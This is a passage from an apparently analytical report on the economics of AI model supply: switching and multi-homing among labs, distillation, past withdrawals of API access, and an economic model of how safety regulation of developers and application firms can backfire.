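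OpenAI extended Cursor's access beyond 12 November without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. The agreement of 2 December gave Grok Build all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. OpenAI attributed the deal to technical progress by the two teams, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

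Neither company explained how the new protections on OpenAI's models and their outputs work. Clubic relays what the news site TechCrunch presented as guesses about the companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted revenue from a popular tool before listing its shares, and SpaceX may have hoped that OpenAI would rent its data centres, as Anthropic does.

### How much one case can prove

Cursor's history shows that a firm that rents its models can move beyond applications. It is much weaker evidence that renting adds competitors at the frontier. Composer 2 started from Moonshot's model, and Grok 4.5 came from a partnership with a lab that was already building frontier models. The number of frontier labs didn't rise. Buying Cursor probably made SpaceX a stronger competitor in coding, but it also ended the independence of the only one of the three leading coding tools that wasn't owned by a lab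 or Microsoft.

Nobody knows what Cursor would have done without access to rented models. It might never have existed, which would support the case for access, or its founders might have raised money to train a model from the start. It is also unclear why Cursor built Composer. If it did so mainly because Claude Code threatened its business, the threat from an integrated supplier encouraged competition, contrary to the opposing argument that such a threat discourages effort.

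Cursor is also famous because it succeeded. Estimating how often renting a model leads a firm to build its own would require following many application firms from their founding, including those that failed and those that chose to keep renting. It would also require counting the large companies that considered building a model but rented one instead.

### Distillation

A buyer can also use the rented model to train a replacement for it. In distillation, a firm sends many questions or tasks to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It usually discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and then trains its own model (the student) to produce the rest. Some versions also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone, but a buyer of API access may get little more than the text.

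Collecting the answers costs very little compared with developing the teacher model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At the December 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, a million examples, each with 500 tokens of question and 2,000 tokens of answer, would cost $21,000, of which $1,000 is for the questions and $20,000 for the answers. The firm would still need a capable model to start from and computing power to train it.

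The student improves most on tasks like those in the examples, and it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Distillation can help a competitor catch up, but imitation alone will rarely take the student past the teacher. A firm that wants to lead also needs other methods, such as having its model attempt programming tasks and rewarding it when the code works.

Distillation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use of customer data. When a programmer working in Cursor accepts a bug fix that Claude wrote, the record of that fix is both Cursor's usage data and Claude's output. Training a new model to reproduce the fix would be distillation, but using the record to learn which bugs programmers struggle with would not.

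The labs' bans on building competing models have not stopped the practice. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Benzinga, Musk testified in a 2026 federal trial in Oakland that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. OpenAI treats the testimony as an admission that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, and points out that xAI's own terms are similar. How much Grok gained is not public. xAI was already a frontier lab, so distillation helped an existing competitor rather than creating a new one.

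American labs have made larger accusations against Chinese developers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Critics replied that American labs had trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. This criticism concerns fairness and doesn't address whether the copying happened. Nobody can tell from the number of exchanges alone how much they improved the Chinese developers' models. If they helped a great deal, the open-weight models that application firms treat as an alternative to the American labs also depend partly on those labs.

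### Whether a ban on building suppresses competition

A ban on developing competing models can discourage a firm even if it would never copy its supplier's outputs. Take the firm that earns 4 by renting and has a 0.7 chance of building a successful model. If it can keep its access while it tries, it expects to earn

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 4 = 4.2

This is better than renting, so it builds. Now suppose that its supplier would cut it off for trying, and that it would earn only 1 if it failed. It then expects

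0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 − 4 = 3.3

The firm keeps renting. Under the ban, building would be worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded about 0.78, up from 0.67. The effect could be larger, because this calculation leaves out the customers the firm would lose while its own model was unfinished.

The firm can avoid the problem if another lab will supply it without such a ban. If all the leading labs have similar terms and enforce them, the firm would have to use an open-weight model while it builds its own. Cursor never had to do this and kept buying from Anthropic and OpenAI while it developed Composer. However, OpenAI supplied it under a custom agreement, so the standard terms may not have applied.

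Labs have a good argument for a narrower ban. If customers were allowed to copy, for thousands of dollars, a model that had cost hundreds of millions to build, labs might raise their prices, keep their best models to themselves or invest less in the next ones. Application firms that don't plan to build a model would then get worse access because a few others do. A ban on training with outputs could therefore increase competition among applications while reducing it among models.

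This argument doesn't justify a ban on models that a customer trains with its own data, and it is even less relevant to competing applications. The main argument for a broad ban is that it is easier to enforce. A lab can see that a customer has released a model, but it can't easily tell how the customer trained it. OpenAI now sells its strongest models to SpaceX, a direct competitor, under an agreement that limits how SpaceX can use the outputs, which suggests that a narrower restriction may sometimes be workable. It is too early to know if those limits work, and a startup with less bargaining power might not get the same offer.

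### When a model developer owns the application

SpaceX now owns both a model and an application that can run other labs' models. Xu and colleagues study this kind of merger in a two-period mathematical model. A developer sells an application firm access to its model, and the firm decides how much effort to put into adapting that model for its users. In the second period, a competing developer offers its own model, and the application firm can switch to it.

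The application firm earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee of w. Use rises one for one with the firm's effort, Q. The effort costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η stands for openness, meaning how much the developer helps firms adapt its model by publishing information, tools or weights. The firm keeps working until more effort would cost more than it brings in, which gives

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c)

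In one of the paper's illustrations, θ is 5, the fee is 2.5, c is 1 and η is 1.5. The application firm's effort is 2.5 × 2.5/2, or about 3.1. If the developer and the application firm merge, the fee disappears. The application side then keeps 5 from each unit of use instead of 2.5, so it doubles its effort to about 6.3.

The merged company is at a disadvantage in the second period because, in the basic version, it must stay with its own model. An independent firm can move to the competitor, which charges only 0.5. It can also reuse much of what the first developer published, which makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt. But the merged company learns from experience, so each unit of use in the first period makes its own model cheaper to adapt in the second. The table applies the paper's formulas to a low and a high value of k, the strength of this learning.

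| | Separate firms | Merged, weak learning (k = 0.05) | Merged, strong learning (k = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first period | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Effort in the second period | 14.1 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Joint profit of developer and application firm | 43.4 | 36.1 | 48.8 |
| Benefit to users | 103.8 | 53.2 | 107.7 |

The column for separate firms is the same at both values because the first developer still does best by charging the high fee, publishing as much as it can and letting the application firm leave in the second period. When learning is weak, merging means giving up a much better alternative, and the companies and their users all lose. When learning is strong, the extra effort in the first period more than makes up for the lost chance to switch.

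A merger can also benefit the companies while leaving their users worse off. With these numbers, it raises joint profit once k exceeds about 0.12, but it benefits users only once k exceeds about 0.17.

The results depend on strong simplifications. Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are equally capable before anyone adapts them, and they leave out research on better models. Their analysis therefore covers competition to improve applications but can't show whether a merger speeds up progress at the frontier. The advantage of switching also depends partly on what the first developer published, and a developer that keeps its weights secret may publish much less.

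In an extension of their economic model, Xu and colleagues let a merged company use the competitor's AI model for part of its work, and total welfare is higher than when the merger rules this out. Grok Build is closer to the extension, given its stated plan to keep offering models from several suppliers. OpenAI's withdrawal would have moved it closer to having only its owner's model, although Claude would still have been available. But the benefit comes from using competing models where they are better, and SpaceX could keep every lab's models on Grok Build's menu and still send most of the work to Grok.

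## How easily application firms can switch, and what happens when access is withdrawn

A lab that also sells its own applications can worsen the service it gives a rival application only until the rival would do better by leaving. The two views of capability competition therefore depend on how easily application firms can switch. Many can now switch for routine work. The evidence that they can switch is weaker for the hardest work, and most of it comes from companies that invest in the labs or sell tools for switching between them.

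### How many suppliers firms use

Two investors' surveys rank the labs differently. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports a survey of 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies that put Anthropic first with 32% of enterprise use, ahead of OpenAI (25%) and Google (20%). The investment firm a16z asked 100 chief information officers at large companies and found that about 56% of their spending on models went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Neither ranking deserves much weight, because Menlo has invested in Anthropic, a16z has invested in OpenAI, and the samples differ. But a16z's respondents expected the three labs to take 89% of their spending in 2026, close to Menlo's estimate of almost 90% for the end of 2025.

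Payment records are better evidence than surveys. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) draws on spending by American businesses that use Ramp for corporate cards and bills. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both labs, or about half of those that paid for AI. But some of them may have bought ChatGPT for one department and Claude Code for another, which wouldn't keep a product running if it lost access to its model.

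Multi-homing, in which one product uses several suppliers' models, is harder to measure. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft and Amazon. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Yet most firms with several models sent over 90% of their work to one, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Two models can come from the same lab, so fewer than half of the firms may have had a second supplier.

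Larger users spread their work more widely. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families. Vercel's AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many labs. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that most applications with over a million requests used 11 or more models, while the smallest usually used one. Sending even a little work to a second lab can reduce a firm's dependence on the first, because the firm has already written and tested the connection to the second.

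### How often they leave

In Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing.

Vercel's customers move much more often. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) compared the models that thousands of its larger customers used in June and July. Three in five had shifted at least a quarter of their work from one model to another. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, by November Vercel had reported that three in four teams using a model at its peak had moved to another within a month, and six in ten had changed lab.

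Menlo's 11% and Vercel's 60% are not comparable, so they don't show that switching between labs rose from 11% to 60% in a year. Menlo asked about a company's supplier, while Vercel followed teams on a service that people choose because it makes switching easy. Clubic makes the same objection.

Customers who leave a model may stay with its maker. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older versions. In August 2026, nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway cut back on it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, the largest group moved to Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token.

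Average switching rates can hide a minority of developers who stay with one model. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* found that many developers who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 stayed with it, while nearly all of those who adopted it in the autumn soon left. It suggests that the first group stayed because the model did exactly what they needed. If so, those are the developers on whom a supplier could impose worse terms, even if the rest switch often.

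Some application firms have left a lab entirely. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek V4. *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, by Tunguz, quotes Lindy as saying that the move saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many of its main tasks. This is the company's account of its own decision, but it suggests that not every application firm needs a leading American lab.

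### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Open-weight models accounted for most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. The table starts with Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the company's July figures. TechCentral.ie reported the August figures, Clubic reported the latest ones, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reported those for September.

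| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 9% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |
| September | 71% | 23% | not reported |
| Latest (November report) | not reported | not reported | about 32% |

Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens because they are cheaper per token. In August, they accounted for 56% of tokens but only 14% of spending, so their average price per token was a quarter of the overall average. Closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, which made their average price almost twice the overall average and about eight times that of open-weight models.

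Firms were sending large amounts of routine work to cheap models and paying much more for work where mistakes are expensive. Even within coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received over 80% of the spending. Vercel concludes that DeepSeek and Claude Opus were never really competing. It adds that two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, had begun to take work that used to go to closed models.

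The token figures suggest that a lot of work can move between suppliers. The spending figures are harder to interpret, because a firm may pay extra for Claude even when OpenAI's best model would do nearly as well. The fall in Anthropic's share to about 32% is consistent with such firms being able to switch, since customers with no alternative couldn't have moved so much spending so quickly. But Vercel sometimes revises its methods, and growth in other kinds of AI, such as video, could have lowered Anthropic's share without any customers leaving.

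The figures have two other limits. Vercel values every request at the public list price, so it misses private discounts. And in its June and July reports, the open-weight shares cover only requests that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai handled on their own servers. Those customers were still renting access to a model, but they are in a safer position than Claude customers because other companies can host the same model. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some open models.

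Large companies outside this sample are moving in the same direction. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and cites cost as a main reason.

### What ties a product to one model

Vercel says changing models on its gateway takes one line of code. That line changes where requests go, but other parts of a product can be harder to move.

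Where the conversation history is stored affects how easily an application can switch models. If the application sends the full history with every request, any model can continue from it. Some labs also offer to store the history on their own servers, so the application sends only the newest message and a reference number. Another lab can't use that number to retrieve the history. Even an application with its own transcript may lack the model's intermediate reasoning, which labs often hide or encrypt.

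Stored input also makes changing suppliers mid-task expensive. At the December 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, 40,000 input tokens cost about 1.2 cents if OpenAI has already stored 90% of them, and 8 cents if it has stored none. A firm that moves the task to another lab pays that lab's full price on the first request. Software that switches back and forth to find the cheapest model could easily increase the bill.

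Prompts tuned to one model also make switching harder, since they may be useless or harmful with the next. Verint's task was forgiving and hardly needed a new prompt, but a long coding job with dozens of interdependent tool calls gives a new model many more chances to go wrong.

Labs also bundle their models with tools such as web search, document storage and a protected place to run code. A firm that relies on these tools has to replace them when it leaves. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that he expects moving data to become a real problem within one to two years, as customers keep more documents and projects inside AI suppliers' products (*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026).

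Application firms usually protect themselves against losing access to a model with a routing layer, software that accepts requests in one format, translates them for each supplier and tries another model if the first one fails. OpenRouter sells this as a service and charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases in 2025. A firm can also keep its own conversation history, run its own tools and maintain a set of test tasks for judging a replacement quickly. These measures don't help much if no other model can do the work.

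Open weights offer stronger protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a firm has downloaded. The firm also keeps any improvements it makes by fine-tuning. Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, says a fine-tuned model cut its response time from two seconds to 350 milliseconds, according to Activant Capital. But a firm that uses open weights has to run the model itself or pay a host, and the developer can stop publishing new versions.

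### How much the labs depend on their customers

A supplier also loses revenue when a customer leaves. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, shows that two customers each brought in 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to ITPro. That is about $550 million each, out of nearly $4.6 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together accounted for about 25% of revenue, and none exceeded 10%.

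Anthropic did not name the two customers, so outsiders can't tell whether either sold a product that competed with Claude Code. Both had real bargaining power, but most buyers have almost none. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The average customer in this group spent $2.2 million, about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. A startup spending that much could depend on Claude to survive, while its departure would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

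Smaller customers matter more when many of them leave together. Usage-based charges made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and ITPro notes that many of its main customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. By early 2026 its long-term commitments to buy computing power exceeded $417 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If a price rise or poor service drove away many customers at once, Anthropic's revenue could fall long before its costs did.

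There was no sign of such a departure up to September. Customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, after allowing for those who had left or cut back, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That average doesn't show how many left, because a few fast-growing customers could outweigh many departures.

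Cloud companies have more power over Anthropic than its other rivals do, and application startups have no comparable power over the labs that supply their models. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and received about 16 cents per dollar of those sales, by Reuters' calculation. Cloud providers' share of sales was 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce the company's access to computing power.

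### Three withdrawals

On 3 June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was expected to buy Windsurf. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve what it had for long-term customers. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since Claude Code competed with Windsurf.

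Windsurf looked for other companies to host Claude, cut its price for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. It had also released its first coding models, the SWE-1 family, a few weeks earlier. So it had alternatives, although its efforts to keep Claude suggest they weren't as good.

Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude. Cognition's products also competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic had probably objected more to OpenAI owning Windsurf than to Windsurf being a competitor. A shortage of computing power that eased over the summer could also explain why Windsurf regained access.

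By 1 August 2025, Anthropic had also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's use of Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5 had breached its terms, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic had an obvious interest in not helping a competing lab. The cut-off had little visible effect on OpenAI, which had its own coding models and released GPT-5 on 7 August.

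The third withdrawal went against the supplier's commercial interest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and an American export-control directive covering the model took effect on 12 June. Karstens told ITPro that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Customers lost access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

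This case comes closest to a clean experiment on how buyers respond, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling. But the disruption was mild, since customers had had Fable for only three days, too short for most to build much around it, and could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3% to 16.1% in June, but it isn't clear how much of this came from the withdrawal.

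When Fable returned, its daily volume on the gateway was almost the same as before, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel takes this to mean that the work came back with different customers. The share of new users is weak evidence for this on its own, because a product that has been on sale for only a few days will gain most of its users later. The flat volume is stronger evidence, because the newcomers would have raised the total if all the original teams had returned and used Fable as much as before. Unless the newcomers used it very little, many of the original teams must have cut back or stayed away.

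### Diversify, build or accept the risk

In the three months after the June withdrawal, open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 29% to 71%. The share had already almost tripled between April and June, and the companies that explain their moves mostly cite cost, so the rise is not clear evidence that firms were protecting themselves against losing access. Some companies do give reasons closer to dependence. According to Activant Capital, Baseten, which hosts open models, says that customers leave closed ones because of price, limits on use, and the inability to own the weights or check how a model has changed. This is weak evidence because Baseten profits from such moves.

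More application firms also began building their own models, but the June withdrawal can't have started the trend. Windsurf had released its own models before Anthropic cut it off, and Cursor had released Composer 2 months before OpenAI gave notice. A threat of withdrawal may have encouraged both firms, as may the lower cost and greater control that any firm gains from having its own model.

Many buyers seem to accept the risk. The new Fable customers in July chose a model that had just been unavailable for 19 days. Earlier in 2026, according to ITPro, the automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects different suppliers' products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, and executives may overestimate the disruption. The poll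 still suggests that many companies know about their dependence and have not removed it.

It can be reasonable for a firm to accept the risk of losing access to a model. Suppose a firm makes $10 million a year in profit, and a 19-day interruption would cost it 30% of its profit for those days, or about $156,000. If the chance of an interruption is 10% a year, a perfect backup is worth only about $15,600 a year, which may not cover the engineering time needed to maintain it. A firm doing routine work can often get a backup for less, because it can use a router and an existing model.

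The coding tool in the earlier example would lose $3.2 million in the first year even after switching to the best available alternative, so a router wouldn't reduce the loss. The firm would need a new model that could do the hardest repairs. At the same 10% risk, avoiding that loss is worth at most $320,000 a year. That might pay for some work on adapting an open-weight model, but it is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The firm will probably keep renting, even though it has more to lose than the firm that can switch.

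## The case that a divided supply chain spends too little on safety

The lab and the application firm both affect how safe a product is. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The lab decides how to train and test the model and which safeguards to build in. The software company checks the summaries for clinical accuracy, arranges human review and watches for errors. If the product becomes safer and sells better, both firms earn more, whichever one did the work.

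Each firm pays for all of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue that work creates. Suppose extra testing would cost the lab $1 million and bring in $1.5 million of sales, which the two firms split equally. The lab would lose $250,000 by testing, even though the two firms together would gain $500,000. The software company faces the same problem with its tests, so both firms may test too little.

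*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar argument from the economics of accident law to AI. When several parties can each reduce a harm, but the rule leaves one of them bearing none of the loss, that party has an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

### A model with two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model the problem mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), building on their *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). The model has a general-purpose developer, representing a frontier lab, and a domain specialist, representing an application firm. The simplest version has one attribute, safety, which starts at zero.

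The developer moves first and raises safety to β₀. The specialist sees this and raises safety to its final level, β₁. The product then earns revenue of rβ₁. The developer receives a share δ and the specialist receives the rest. Costs are quadratic, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Since the developer anticipates the specialist's response, the solution starts with the specialist. One more unit of safety brings the specialist (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It stops when these are equal:

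β₁ − β₀ = (1 − δ)r/(2c₁)

The specialist adds this amount whatever the developer has done, so each unit the developer adds raises final safety by one unit. That unit brings the developer δr and costs it 2c₀β₀, which gives

β₀ = δr/(2c₀)

With a revenue factor r of 2, cost factors of 1 and equal shares, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1.0. Each earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

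A single company doing both jobs would receive 2 for each unit of safety instead of 1, so it would do twice as much safety work at each stage. Final safety would be 2.0, and total profit would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. The company would still count only the safety that customers pay for, so it could spend too little on preventing harm to other people.

In this example, each firm ignores the other's share of the revenue, but neither is free-riding, because the specialist adds 0.5 even if the developer does nothing. Free-riding would appear if customers valued further improvements less once a product was safe, since the developer's work would then reduce the specialist's reason to add more. It also appears when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

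### Why a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.9 and asks nothing of the developer. This rule can do harm even though the firms already reach 1.0 without it. If the developer spends nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9 itself. It will do so because it still earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, compared with nothing if it withdraws the product.

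The developer then earns 0.9, up from 0.75. It stops its safety work, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring.

Without the floor, the developer would have lost money by stopping, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.5 and the developer would have earned 0.5. With the floor, the developer gives up 0.1 of revenue and saves 0.25 in costs. Floors between 0.75 and 1.0 all backfire in this example. Below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so both firms carry on as before.

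A floor of 1.2 can't reduce safety, because any product that meets it is safer than the unregulated one. The developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist, but it can't leave all of it, because reaching 1.2 alone would cost the specialist 1.44 and bring in only 1.2. The developer therefore raises safety to about 0.10 itself, just enough for the specialist to break even, and the developer's profit rises to about 1.19.

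Laufer and colleagues prove that, with one attribute and quadratic costs, at least one weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A weak floor is one no higher than the level the firms would have reached without a rule. The proof doesn't show that most weak floors backfire. In the example, any floor below 0.75 has no effect.

A regulator is unlikely to knowingly set a safety floor below current practice, but it could easily do so by accident when a single rule covers very different products. In an illustration by Laufer and colleagues with three specialists in different fields, a common floor of 1.2 lowers safety in two of the fields.

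### Floors on both firms

A floor on the developer changes this result. The table keeps the same revenue, costs and equal shares.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
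| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Developer 1.0, specialist 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 make the product safer and leave both firms better off than with no rule. Floors of 1.0 and 2.0 make them do what a single company would have done.

The firms can't solve this by promising each other to do more on safety. Once the developer has made its contribution, the specialist earns most by adding 0.5, whatever it promised. The developer also does best to stop at 0.5. Requiring a minimum from both firms makes the promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

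A minimum safety requirement for the developer can be too low to stop safety from falling. If the developer must reach 0.2 and the specialist 0.9, the developer earns 0.86 by doing the minimum, and safety still falls to 0.9. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5, the level it already reached before any rule, would keep the rules from ever lowering safety.

A contract that set a minimum amount of safety work for each firm could serve the same purpose as regulation. But each firm would need to check that the other had done the work, which is hard for a buyer that has only API access. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, adds that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. A buyer might therefore struggle to prove that its supplier had broken the contract.

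The European Union's rules are more like floors on both firms than a floor on the specialist alone. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, those that build systems with them and those that deploy the systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive also extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software. The model can't show whether these duties are strict enough, and Laufer says it doesn't measure any existing law.

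### When the firms bargain over their shares

The firms might try to keep a floor from backfiring by dividing the revenue differently. Without a floor, and with equal cost factors, the division changes how much each firm contributes to safety but not the total. A developer with an 80% share would raise safety to 0.8, and the specialist would add 0.2 to bring it to 1.

Laufer and colleagues also let the firms agree on shares after learning the rule but before doing any safety work. They simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and shares for a product with both safety and performance. They modelled the bargain in three standard ways, with the firms choosing the shares that maximised the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the smaller of the two profits. Some floors backfired under each model.

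Bargaining can still affect safety. In the one-attribute example with a floor of 0.9, firms that maximised the product of their profits would give the developer just under 20% of revenue. A developer with such a small share would have done little safety work anyway, so it saves little by stopping, and final safety stays at 1.0.

Firms that maximised the smaller profit would give the developer 27.5%. The developer would do no safety work, final safety would fall to 0.9, and each firm would earn 0.495 instead of the 0.75 it earned without a rule. A floor of 0.98 would backfire under either kind of bargain. In this example, bargaining narrows the range of floors that backfire but doesn't eliminate it.

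### Performance and safety together

The fuller version of the model adds performance, so both firms decide how much to improve each attribute. An interaction term in the costs allows safety work to make performance work cheaper or more expensive. If a firm improves performance by a and safety by b, its cost with the other cost factors set to 1 is

a² + b² + 2kab

A positive k means that the two kinds of work interfere with each other. Suppose performance and safety each have a revenue factor of 2 and the firms share revenue equally. Unregulated safety is 1.0 when k is zero, as before, but falls to about 0.67 when k is 0.5, because each firm does less of both kinds of work.

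Laufer and colleagues prove that if both firms would improve both performance and safety without a rule, some weak safety floor on the specialist would lower safety. With these numbers, the firms meet that condition whenever k is below 1, even if safety work makes performance work considerably more expensive. If the firms would have worked only on performance, safety without a rule would be zero, so a floor couldn't lower it.

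The theorem as printed sets the floor just below the developer's own level of safety, which appears to be a mistake. In the worked example, that floor would be just below 0.5 and would change nothing. In the simulations, a floor backfires when it is set just below the final level of safety.

A safety floor can also affect performance. When k is positive, safety interferes with performance, and each extra unit of safety the floor requires from the specialist reduces its performance improvement by k units. In the simulations with a floor on the specialist alone, the developer improved only performance and left safety to the specialist. When the interference was strong, the specialist stopped improving performance. With a floor on the developer alone and very strong interference, the developer handled safety and the specialist improved performance.

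Floors slightly above the unregulated levels can also raise both firms' profits in the two-attribute version, as long as safety and performance don't interfere with each other too strongly. The proof also excludes cases where they help each other very strongly. In those cases, the market may already reward joint improvement enough, so forcing both firms to do more safety work might not raise their profits.

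### How well the assumptions fit AI firms

With only one supplier, the specialist must accept the developer's terms or drop the product. An alternative supplier can keep the rule from backfiring if it is good enough. If the specialist could earn 0.65 elsewhere, a developer facing the 0.9 floor would have to raise safety to 0.4 to keep it as a customer. The developer would then earn 0.74, slightly less than the 0.75 it earned before the rule. It would therefore return to its original safety level of 0.5, and final safety would return to 1.0.

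If the specialist could earn only 0.3 elsewhere, the developer could keep the specialist by raising safety to about 0.13, and the floor would still backfire. Dependence therefore lets the developer shift more of the safety work onto the specialist. A choice of suppliers offers little protection if they all respond to the rule by cutting their own safety work, but it helps more if they compete to offer safer models.

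Real labs also sell one model to many kinds of customer, which gives them more reason to make it safe. If the developer in the example sold to three identical specialists in separate markets, its safety work would bring in revenue from all three, so it would raise safety to 1.5 instead of 0.5, and each product would reach 2.0. But the developer would also have more spending to cut, so a common safety floor on the specialists would backfire if set anywhere from about 1.26 up to 2.0.

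The specialists in that example don't compete with each other. Competition within one market could push them to spend more on safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model where specialists compete.

Treating safety as a single number may be the least realistic assumption. It implies that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves undone. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that safeguards in the model itself stop it revealing sensitive training data more reliably than separate safeguards in every application. But a lab can't foresee every risk that arises once an application firm connects the model to the firm's tools. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), other failures come from how the parts interact, and tests of models or finished applications can miss them.

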